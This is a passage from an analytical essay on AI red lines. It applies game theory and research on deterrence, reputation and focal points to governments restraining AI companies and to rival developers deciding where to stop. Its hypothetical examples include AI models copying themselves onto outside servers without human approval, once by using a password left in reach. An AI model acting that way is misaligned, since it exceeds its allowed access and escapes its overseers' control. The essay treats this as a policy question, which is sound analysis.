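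An issuer with a good record can leave more crossings unanswered before its red line stops deterring. If companies begin 90% sure that the governments are firm, they expect a response with probability 0.82. A single silence lowers that probability to 0.5, which is still high enough to deter them.

These figures concern a second crossing of the same line. Now take a different one, for instance a ban by the same governments on releasing models that can design a pathogen. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the probability, in a company's estimate, that the same disposition governs both lines. If it does, the company expects a response with probability 0.18. If it doesn't, the silence over self-copying is irrelevant and the company still expects 0.5. Its overall estimate is

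0.18ρ + 0.5(1 − ρ) = 0.5 − 0.32ρ.

With the same gains, penalties and chance of detection as before, the pathogen line stops deterring when this falls below 0.3125, which happens once ρ exceeds about 0.59. A company that thinks the two subjects have little to do with each other will still obey the pathogen line after seeing a crossing of the copying line go unanswered.

Schelling's argument implies a high ρ, at least among the threats one government makes to one adversary. His critics say it is close to zero. A high ρ both hurts and helps the issuer. If silence about self-copying would ruin the governments' other lines, the governments have a strong reason to respond, and companies that understand this will take the threat more seriously. If ρ is zero, silence doesn't damage the other lines, so protecting them gives the governments no reason to respond.

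### Do observers learn from the past?

The best-known critics are Jonathan Mercer (*Reputation and International Politics*, 1996) and Daryl Press (*Calculating Credibility*, 2005). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarise both. Mercer draws on psychology to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character, because they did not want it to be firm, but attribute its backing down to the circumstances of that crisis. On his account, a government can earn a reputation for resolve but not for irresolution. In the model, this means ρ is low after a silence and higher after a response.

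Press studied European politics in the 1930s and US-Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. They looked at the opponent's military power and how much it had at stake in the current dispute. Ted Hopf had earlier found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in less important regions. If these critics are right, a company wondering whether governments will enforce the pathogen line should ignore their silence over self-copying and ask whether they can now do without its products.

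Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make two objections to the critics. First, leaders judge an opponent's interests partly by its past behaviour, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two they rely on. A leader who says "they don't care enough about those islands to fight" may have learned this from another dispute years earlier and no longer mention that dispute. Second, the critics looked mostly at decisions during crises, when leaders concentrate on fresh information such as troop movements. The past should matter more beforehand, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

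Their example is the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain always made a deal over its colonial possessions. He had in mind the Suez crisis of 1956 and, more recently, Rhodesia. This belief influenced the decision to invade, but a historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct trace of it. The case is also a warning to would-be crossers, because Argentina drew the wrong lesson from Britain's past, and Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

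To test the argument more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other in each year. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force. This reputation score was highest in the year after the country yielded and fell to zero over ten years. They controlled for military power, distance, alliances and democracy. They also controlled for the number of disputes the country had recently been in, because a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to face a new challenge.

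A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Leaving out new challenges by the country that had won the concession reduced the increase from over 100% to about 60%, so governments that had only watched also seem to have learned something, though less. Firmness had an effect too, since a country with no military victory in the previous ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had fought and won the year before.

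The effect of yielding depended heavily on the subject of the dispute. A country that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A change of leader did not erase the effect of having yielded.

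These results cover real governments over nearly two centuries, but they are observational. A country may yield because of some weakness that later challengers can see for themselves, and the controls would capture only part of that. The finding held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which rules out any weakness that never changes. Yielding in a militarised dispute also isn't quite what the five governments do when they stay silent, because an issuer who ignores a crossing may never enter a confrontation, let alone lose one. The results are therefore more direct evidence that reputations exist than of how much harm silence does.

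Most later work has reached similar conclusions. According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and attach to both states and their leaders. Its sources for the claim about states and leaders include Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, who used survey experiments. Researchers randomly vary the past behaviour described in a scenario and compare the answers, so that this behaviour is the only systematic difference between groups. That removes the doubt about hidden weaknesses, but survey respondents may not judge a scenario as ministers would when deciding whether to risk a war.

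*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* suggests that people apply lessons from one subject to very different ones. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed thousands of striking air traffic controllers. An aide to Tip O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, reported that this had impressed Soviet officials. If a labour dispute could affect what Moscow expected of Reagan in a crisis, then ρ may sometimes be well above zero even for threats that seem unrelated. But this is one aide's report of what officials said, and the dismissals may not have changed how they acted.

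The two sides partly agree. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that power and interests matter a great deal during crises, and that their results don't support the strong form of Schelling's argument. In War on the Rocks, they point to similar patterns elsewhere, for example that governments which make concessions to one separatist group are more likely to face others. A critic who replied there denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another, but granted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries. The remaining disagreement is mostly about ρ, or how far a lesson from one dispute applies to others. The evidence suggests that ρ is high for a similar dispute with the same adversary and lower when the subject or challenger is different.

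### Syria, 2012 to 2018

A famous recent example of an unanswered crossing involves the red line that President Barack Obama drew over Syria's chemical weapons. Asked about the weapons at a press conference on 20 August 2012, he said it would be a red line if the United States began to see "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus and have enormous consequences, but he did not specify how many weapons would cross the line or what the consequences would be.

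By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It promised military support to the Syrian opposition. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs near Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, though other estimates were much lower. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to assign blame. The United States and its allies blamed the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who denied responsibility.

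People across the world now expected American missile strikes. The US Navy moved destroyers into the eastern Mediterranean. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to authorise it, and it soon looked as though Congress would refuse. On 9 September a reporter asked the Secretary of State, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said that Assad could hand over all of his chemical weapons within a week, but that he wasn't about to do it. Russia took up the idea within hours. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical disarmament. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. By late June 2014 it had given up all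 of its declared stockpile, about 1,300 tonnes.

The attacks continued. From 2014 international investigators found repeated use of chlorine as a weapon, and they held Syrian government forces responsible for several of the attacks. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, which suggested that Syria had kept or remade some of the chemical weapons it had promised to give up. Three days later Obama's successor, Donald Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that the US government said the attack had come from. In April 2018, after another chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, American, British and French forces struck three sites connected with the chemical weapons programme.

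Assad's crossing went unanswered in 2013 in the sense that the strike most people expected never came. But he gave up most of a valuable chemical arsenal while American warships were still within range. A few days of bombing would probably have destroyed much less of it. Obama's threat failed to deter the attack at Ghouta, but with Russian help it then compelled this concession.

Someone who shares Schelling's view will point out that Assad's forces turned to chlorine within months of the deal, and that Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in February and March 2014. Many of Obama's critics said that President Vladimir Putin had seen him back down over Syria. For that to explain Crimea, ρ would have to be very high, because the threat over Syria concerned a different adversary, continent and kind of act.

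A reader of Press would answer that Putin did not need Syria to predict what the United States would do. Crimea mattered far more to Russia than to Washington, and Putin knew that the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, even though the George W. Bush administration had shown that it was willing to use force and had well over 100,000 troops in Iraq. The disarmament deal also suggests that Obama had not lost all credibility, since Assad is unlikely to have given up his stockpile if he was sure that the United States would not attack.

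The later strikes don't settle the matter. In the firm-or-soft model, Trump's missiles in 2017 should have restored the expected response to where it had been before Ghouta, yet the attack at Douma followed a year later. Perhaps Assad still expected punishment but doubted it would be worse than damage to a single air base, which he was willing to accept. For Crimea, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's point about the Falklands suggests that records of what Putin and his advisers said in the months before February 2014 would be more informative than anything they said once the operation had begun.

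The effect on the chemical weapons ban as a shared rule is separate from the effect on American credibility, and belongs with the coordinating function of red lines. The choice of chlorine is the most instructive detail for the threat itself. Chlorine has many ordinary industrial uses, so Syria did not have to hand it over, and it usually kills fewer people than sarin. Using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty, but it was much less clear that a few barrels amounted to "a whole bunch of chemical weapons".

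### Salami tactics

Schelling calls this way of getting around a threat salami tactics, because the crosser takes one thin slice at a time. He thought a child must have invented them. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. If his parents don't object, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades about, going no deeper at first. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

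The method works because almost every commitment is vague about minor violations. No government will start a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border, so some trespasses must be too small to trigger the threat, and usually nobody knows exactly where that limit is. The crosser can probe for it and claim that each probe was an accident. The crosser can retreat without visibly backing down if the issuer objects, and any trespass that draws no objection becomes a precedent.

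In the firm-or-soft model, small crossings can weaken a threat that nobody has openly defied. Suppose a company releases a model that copies itself onto an outside server only when a user has left a password within its reach. Whether this counts as copying itself "without human help" is debatable. Firm governments would respond to such a doubtful crossing perhaps 60% of the time, and soft ones 10%. If the governments say nothing, the probability that they are firm falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the expected probability of a response to a clear crossing falls to 0.35, which is just enough to deter. After a second doubtful crossing and a second silence, the expected probability of a response falls to 0.23, which is too low to deter the company from releasing a model that needs no password at all. The governments lose their deterrent even though they had good excuses for both silences.

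In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) studies the bolder version of this tactic, the fait accompli, in which one side takes a gain and leaves the other to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. He argues that states in a crisis mostly look for gaps in each other's red lines and take as much as they can without overtly attacking, rather than trying to convince each other of their willingness to fight. Altman finds that red lines are especially vulnerable if they have any of four weaknesses, all kinds of grey area. One of his two case studies is the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and 1949. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without firing on anyone, and the Western powers flew supplies in, which left the Soviets to decide whether to shoot down the planes.

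Altman also compiled a list of land grabs since 1918, two-thirds of which targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or a poorly defined stretch of border. States gained territory far more often by seizing it than by threatening the owner into giving it up. He counted 112 successful seizures by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). His recent book covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports the book's conclusion that small seizures have become the main form of conquest, because states that once began conquests with war now try to avoid it. States sometimes misjudge how the other side will react, and Altman traces many of the wars since 1945 to such mistakes.

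The seizures that succeed tend to be minor. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land, and true faits accomplis cluster around long-running disputes. An issuer may give up a rocky island because it is worth little, but still be ready to fight for a city. So the figures do not show that a challenger can take anything it wants by taking a little at a time.

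Altman's explanation differs from Schelling's argument about reputation, and it has worse implications for some red lines. If challengers advance through gaps in a red line, the issuer can be credible and still lose ground, because its threat does not cover what they did. Answering every clear crossing would protect the issuer's reputation but would not close the gaps.

Altman and Miller apply the theory to nuclear proliferation. A state that wants to stop another from getting the bomb might draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice leaves the other side with different ways to advance. A line at enrichment comes early, but power stations also need enriched uranium, so the other government can claim an innocent purpose. Outsiders can easily miss a weapon being built. A test is hard to hide, but a state that has tested a weapon already knows how to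 make one. Governments face much the same choice when deciding whether to draw an AI line at large training runs, at a dangerous capability or at a public release.

In slides published by the American research firm NSI (2018), Altman warns that declaring a line clearly "is no panacea". He thinks trip-wires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and cites West Berlin as the precedent, though setting one up can provoke the other side. Schelling suggests an easier alternative. An issuer who cannot respond to every small trespass can occasionally respond harshly to one without warning, so that anyone tempted by a loophole has to worry that theirs will be the one punished. A regulator could do this by choosing a few doubtful releases at random for a full investigation and suspending sales until it has finished. It would need to avoid punishing companies that had obeyed the line.

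### When the next line has a different issuer or crosser

Schelling wrote about two superpowers that faced each other for decades. After an AI company sees a crossing go unanswered, the next line it considers may be one that someone else drew on a different subject, and the governments may never have dealt with that company before. The evidence from states bears on some of these differences.

If a later crossing differs only in who commits it, much of the lesson from the first probably carries over. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's bystanders learned from disputes they had taken no part in, although the effect was weaker. A rival developer is likely to be an attentive bystander, since it sells similar products under the same rules. But it should ask why the governments kept quiet. If they spared the first company because their hospitals depend on its models, a newcomer that supplies no hospitals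 has no reason to expect the same treatment. If they kept quiet because the model gained its ability by accident, a company that crosses on purpose can't count on their patience either.

An unanswered crossing is even weaker evidence about how governments will enforce a line on a different subject, as the contrast between territorial and other disputes suggests. The five governments may have let self-copying pass because they privately thought the danger was exaggerated, but they could still take pathogens very seriously. In the earlier model, a company that puts ρ at 0.7 expects them to enforce the pathogen line with probability 0.28, so it releases its AI model. If it puts ρ at 0.3, it expects a probability of 0.40 and holds back.

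When the issuers differ, the studies of reputation offer almost no guidance, because they measure what observers learn about the country that backed down. Schelling's argument doesn't apply directly either, since it assumes one government behind all the threats. If the five governments ignore a crossing, Japan has not broken any promise. But on the critics' own theory, observers could still learn something from the silence. If observers judge by interests, and the governments backed down because they could not do without the company's models, then observers will expect any other government that depends on those models to back down too. ρ can therefore be high between two issuers that have never made a commitment together, because they are in the same position.

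Suppose the line is a joint one, so that all five governments must act for the exclusion to take effect. Each is firm or soft at even odds, as before, and they decide independently. The company then expects a joint response with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If the governments fail to respond, its estimate that any one of them would act alone on some other line falls only from 0.5 to 0.48, because the fault could lie with any of the other four. The failure hardly damages each government's credibility, but only because the joint threat was barely credible to begin with. A trip-wire has the opposite effect, because if all five legislatures vote to stop an automatic exclusion, each has visibly backed down.

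Companies also draw red lines, sometimes the same ones. When the US Department of Defense threatened to punish Anthropic unless it met the department's demands, Anthropic refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's main red lines also ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Insists He Also Has Principles as Anthropic's Pentagon Stand-Off Continues* calls these the same lines that Anthropic had held to. If one of the two companies gave way, the department would learn mainly about that company, since the other has different managers and customers. Yet the other company's refusal would lose much of its force, even if the department fully believed it, because the department could buy what it wanted from the company that had given way.

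## How a red line gives rivals a shared place to stop

Developers deciding whether to halt at a dangerous capability often depend on each other's choices, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they faced the Pentagon's demands. A developer that stops alone lets a rival take the lead, so it may stop only if it expects the rival to stop at the same point. A red line can create that expectation without any threat.

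### Meeting without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parachutists who land in unfamiliar country with identical maps and no way to talk. They must find each other quickly to be rescued. Neither can work out where the other will go, because the other is trying to do the same. They need a focal point, a place that each will expect the other to choose. When Schelling gave people a map much like the one in the book, seven out of eight chose the bridge.

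He tried other puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. Asked to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When people had to tick the same square in a grid of sixteen, 24 of 41 ticked the one in the top left corner. Most of those asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When people had to name the same sum of money, 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000, and only three wrote a number that was not a power of ten.

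Two people drawn at random from the heads-or-tails sample would match about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. In the grid, choices of the top left corner alone would produce a match 34% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

A focal point needs to be conspicuous, and it helps if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. What people find conspicuous depends on who they are. Schelling thought that only people trained in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

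Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested such questions more carefully by comparing people who could give any answer with people who had to match a partner. Those trying to match agreed much more often, which suggests that they were looking for an answer their partner would also look for, rather than just writing down whatever came to mind. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report in their review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, that researchers have widely replicated these results.

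### From meeting places to limits in war

Rivals usually want to meet at different places. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each send troops to a line on a map. Each wants as much land as possible, but if their lines overlap or leave a gap, the armies fight. Of the 43 people who tried it, 28 drew their line exactly along the map's river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. Schelling summed up the argument for such a place as "If not here, where?" The river could work even if it divided the land unfairly, because a commander who disliked it could not name another line that his opponent would be likely to choose.

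Schelling thought focal points also matter when rivals can talk. A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there. If he retreats to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

Schelling then turned to limits in war. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely through a tacit agreement. "No gas" was a rule that needed no explanation. The two sides might have preferred to allow gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, and such a rule might have been fairer, but each side would have had to guess which version the other had in mind. Similarly, when the United States helped the French in Indochina, it sent equipment but no troops. A government can show that it is sending no troops much more easily than it can show that it will only ever send a few.

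Schelling concluded that rivals who haven't fully negotiated a limit will converge only on one that differs from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He also concluded that they must be ready to accept a limit that favours one of them, since it may be the only one they can both find. He claimed only that this showed where to look for an agreement, not that it made one likely. The fact that rivals refrained from using gas doesn't show how much the focal point contributed, because each side also had reason to fear that the other would use gas in return.

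The issuer of a focal line does not need power over the rivals. In one of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same letter out of five, and each knew only their own prizes. One player proposed R before the organiser cut off communication. Of the nine people who received this proposal, eight chose R, although it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. A campaign or a UN body could likewise give AI developers a shared place to stop by naming a clear condition, which the Global Call has not done.

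A proposed red line is weaker if it has competitors. Hendrycks would draw a line at AI research without human involvement, while MIRI would draw one at chip factories or data centres. A company that dislikes the most obvious line can also try to make it stand out less. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to agree, without talking, on how to share a $25 tax, and most split it into $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people fell back on equal shares. A company could similarly propose so many definitions of "self-replication" that none stood out.

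### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers approach a red line at the same time, and each must decide whether to stop before it sees what the other does. The payoffs to either of them, in arbitrary units, are:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 4 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both stop, but a developer that stops alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will stop. Stopping is worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The developer should stop if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* exceeds 2/3.

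Two rival developers who would each stop if they expected the other to stop are in what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both stop and one where both continue, because each developer does best by matching what it expects the other to do. The developers can therefore end up in a race that they both dislike, even if neither is reckless.

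A red line helps by raising *p*. If a developer is 90% sure that its rival wants to stop somewhere, but three places seem equally plausible, the probability that the rival stops at any particular one is only 0.3. If a red line makes one place stand out enough that a rival who wants to stop would pick it 80% of the time, the probability for that place rises to 0.72, which is just enough. The rival must make the same calculation, so the line works best when it is common knowledge, meaning that each developer knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

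The developers could also make stopping less risky. If a developer that stopped alone could restart quickly and still earn 1, it would stop whenever *p* exceeded 1/2. The more a developer could earn by continuing alone, the more confident it would need to be before stopping. If continuing alone earned it 3.5, *p* would have to exceed 0.8, and at 3.9 it would have to exceed about 0.95.

If the payoff of continuing alone rises to 5, continuing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while stopping is still worth 4*p*. Stopping would be better only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a developer that is certain its rival will stop gets 5 by continuing and 4 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer continues and gets 2, although both would get 4 if both stopped. A focal point helps people choose between stable outcomes, but here there is only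 one, so both developers will cross even a famous and perfectly clear line.

### Which game are developers playing?

The case for the assurance game starts from a shared danger. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If they meant it, they believe that racing ahead alone could destroy the winner along with everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with ours, exceeds the advantage of being first.

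The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma above if any crossing, by either developer, costs both of them *x* on average. Stopping is now worth 4*p* − *x*(1 − *p*), because the rival may still cause the disaster. Continuing is worth 2 + 3*p* − *x*. Stopping is better when

*p* > 2 / (1 + *x*).

If *x* is 2, the developer should stop when *p* exceeds 2/3, as in the original assurance game. Raising *x* to 9 lowers that threshold to 0.2, so a greater danger makes the developers easier to coordinate.

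Tan himself reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model the race is already under way, and each developer assumes the other will go ahead. If the rival is going to risk catastrophe anyway, a developer that waits faces the same danger and also loses the prize. The harm from catastrophe appears on both sides of its calculation and cancels out. In the inequality, *p* is then 0, and no value of *x* is large enough. So Tan and Abraham's team differ in what they assume developers expect of each other, rather than in whether they think developers fear disaster. A focal point could change those expectations.

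Tan's cancellation also requires the probability of disaster to be the same whether one developer goes ahead or two. That assumption seems too strong. Two companies racing each other may test less than one with a safe lead, and every extra project is another chance for something to go wrong. If stopping reduces the danger even when the rival continues, a developer may have reason to stop alone.

The case for the prisoner's dilemma rests mainly on the size of the prize. Tan assumes that the first to build AGI gains lasting military and economic dominance, and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Some people in the industry hold similar views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One expected the first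 developer to automate AI research to gain permanent control over AI's future. Another, a startup founder, thought companies could hardly afford to hold a model back when they had to raise another $20 billion every year.

Others gave reasons to think the prize is smaller. In three of the interviews, people said rivals might learn the secrets anyway, through staff who change jobs, espionage or parallel discovery. A developer that continued alone would then gain a lead of perhaps a few months, which makes a payoff of 3 more plausible than 5. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly doubt there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI at an accelerating pace, and that Chinese companies mainly want useful products. A company with that outlook expects to gain less from winning, but it also sees less danger and so has less reason to stop.

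The developers may therefore disagree about which game they are in. A developer that would get only 3 from continuing alone might be willing to stop if its rival did. But if it believes the rival expects 5, it must assume the rival will continue, so it continues too. A red line can't get both to stop unless each also believes the other would gain from mutual restraint.

Some remedies change the payoffs. Tan suggests that developers agree in advance to share the winnings. Suppose a developer that continued alone and earned 5 had to give 1.5 to the one that stopped. It would keep 3.5, and stopping would be best whenever *p* exceeded 1/2. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a game in which a focal point could help, but someone would have to enforce the transfer. Tan's other remedy, making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, also needs an enforcer.

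### When rivals prefer different lines

Even developers in an assurance game may favour different stopping places. A company with very large data centres would lose most from a limit on computing power, while one whose AI agents already do much of its research would lose most from a limit on autonomous research. Each might still prefer the other's favoured line to having no line.

Schelling found that people could still coordinate when their interests differed. In an unequal version of heads or tails, one player got $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the prizes were reversed if both chose tails. About seven in ten people in each role chose heads. At those rates, a random pair would match only 58% of the time, compared with 76% in the version where both players cared only about matching. Schelling emphasised that this was better than chance, but his data also show that a small conflict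 of interest can make coordination much less reliable.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, studied this effect more systematically. They asked people in Chicago to choose between two skyscrapers while imagining they were playing with a University of Chicago student. When matching paid both players $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, the city's best-known skyscraper. In other versions, matching paid one player $101 or $110 instead, and the building determined which player got more. The Sears Tower's fame then influenced choices much less.

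They also ran a version with options labelled X and Y. When both players got $5 for matching on either, 76% chose X, so a random pair would match 64% of the time. The researchers then changed the prizes so that one player got more for matching on X and the other got more for matching on Y. With prizes of $5 and $5.10, the matching rate fell to 38%, which is worse than tossing coins. With $5 and $6 it was 46%, and with $5 and $10 it was 47%.

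A ten-cent difference in payoffs disrupted coordination so much because players tried to outguess each other. Players favoured by X chose it less often than players disadvantaged by it. When the difference was larger, most players chose the option that paid them more. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) found that raising the stakes improved coordination when payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal. The enormous stakes of AI development may therefore not be enough to make rivals settle on a line.

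A focal point can survive a modest conflict of interest, but perhaps not a large one. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) consider it too extreme to conclude from Crawford's results that every conflict destroys a focal point. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers put two valuable discs on a table and asked each player to claim one or both. If both players claimed the same disc, neither got anything. When one disc lay close to each player, people could use closeness as a clue. This clue raised the share of the available money that players earned from 47% to 84% when the discs were worth the same, and from 49% to 65% when they were worth 6 and 5. It made no significant difference when they were worth 10 and 1.

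Communication also helps rivals coordinate. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which matching choices gave one player 600 points and the other 200, so each player preferred a different match. Without communication, they settled on a particular player's favourite 19% of the time. When that player could send one non-binding message stating their intended choice, they did so 96% of the time. An announcement by one developer of where it will stop might therefore help more than a long list of possible lines, provided its rivals would rather stop there than race.

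However, people seem to rely less on what is conspicuous when they have time to bargain. In a later version of the disc game, players could exchange offers for 90 seconds. They mostly tried first to claim all the available money and then to split it as equally as possible. Closeness mattered only when several divisions were equally good by those standards. Governments that negotiate a line might likewise pass over the most obvious one if it burdens one side much more than the other.

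All of these experiments involve strangers playing for small sums, while AI developers know each other well and will meet again. Some differences favour the developers. Companies decide in teams, and pairs of people who decide together find the focal choice more often than individuals do, at least when payoffs are not too unequal. But cultural differences can make coordination harder. Jackson and Xing (2014) found that American and Indian players responded differently when the experimenters drew attention to an unequal outcome. Developers in San Francisco and Beijing may likewise differ on which line seems obvious.

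### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A red line can be clear even when the danger behind it is uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation. In groups of ten, each person could give up money to help the group avoid a catastrophe, and every member lost a large sum if the group contributed too little. Most groups succeeded when they knew they needed to contribute 150 units, but cooperation collapsed when the required amount could be anything from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

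Uncertainty about which step in AI research would trigger a catastrophe can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten developers each gain 5 from taking another step, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If everyone knows that the next step triggers the catastrophe, nobody takes it. But if the trigger is equally likely to be any of the next 100 steps, the next one carries a 1% risk. The developer who takes it gains 5 and loses only 1 on average, so it is worth taking. The average loss to all ten developers together is 10, twice what the step gains.

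The developers would stop if they knew more precisely where the danger lay. If the trigger lay somewhere in the next ten steps, the first step would carry a 10% risk and an expected loss of 10, more than the developer taking it would gain. The expected loss would fall below the gain only if the range were wider than 20 steps. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty about the threshold and found a similar dividing line. People often avoided disaster when the range was narrow but almost never did when it was wide.

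Drawing a red line in the middle of a wide range therefore does not solve the problem, because developers who know the line is only a guess can each reason that one more step is probably harmless. Research that locates the danger more precisely could do more for coordination than a sharper definition of the line. A shared line may still hold if developers expect the first crossing to end everybody's restraint, because crossing it then risks much more than the small danger of the step itself.

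### Computing power, autonomous research and self-replication

Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that a line could be both easy to check and close to the danger. One forecasting researcher said of the fear of runaway self-improvement, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes".

A limit on the computing power used to train a model is the easiest red line to state as a number, and crossings are relatively easy to detect. But computing power is continuous, so only round numbers stand out, and lawmakers have already picked different ones. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for extra duties, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. Developers also keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so over time dangerous models fall below a fixed limit. One researcher at an AI company predicted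 that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

A limit on autonomous AI research is closer to what people fear. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But this limit is the hardest of the three to use as a stopping place because, as MIRI objected to Hendrycks, AI's share of the work grows gradually. A developer could instead set the limit at a score on a research test, which its rivals could check. However, a model could do well on the test without being able to run a research programme, or speed up research a great deal despite failing.

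A ban on self-replication comes closest to Schelling's "no gas". A group of AI scientists declared in Beijing that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The ban on copying is a limit in kind, while the ban on improving is mostly a matter of degree. Even the ban on copying depends heavily on what counts as "approval", since companies copy models between servers every day. Self-replication is also only loosely related to danger, because a model that copies itself onto an undefended server in a test may be unable to survive on the internet, where people would try to find it and shut it down.

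A red line can coordinate rivals without being perfectly placed, just as a river can keep two armies apart without being the best border. One former researcher at an AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a crude rule is often easier for rivals to recognise than a subtle one. But if the line comes so early that stopping means giving up a great deal of harmless progress, mutual restraint might be worth only 2.5 to each developer instead of 4. Each would then do better by continuing alone, which is worth 3, than by stopping together, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A line that comes too late may leave developers no time to stop before the damage is done.

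The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured more transparency. Their views are useful mainly for the reasons behind them, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample was not random. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, so not all objections to enforcement apply to a line that works as a focal point. The objection about verification does apply, because a developer that cannot see whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop. One researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were keeping to the rules. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies with models that can do AI research to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them.

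Several of the sceptics preferred mandatory reporting to red lines, but the two can work together. Suppose one developer stops and reports this in a way its rival can check before deciding what to do. In the assurance game, the rival then gets 4 for stopping and 3 for continuing, so it stops too. The first developer can foresee this, so stopping first carries little risk. If continuing alone is instead worth 5, the rival does better by continuing once it has confirmed that the first developer has stopped.

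## What an unanswered crossing does to the shared stopping place

A developer that stops at a shared line relies on its rivals to stop there too. When somebody crosses and nobody responds, people may stop believing the issuer's threats, but a line that works as a focal point doesn't depend on those threats. It fails when rivals no longer expect each other to stop.

### How the expectation falls

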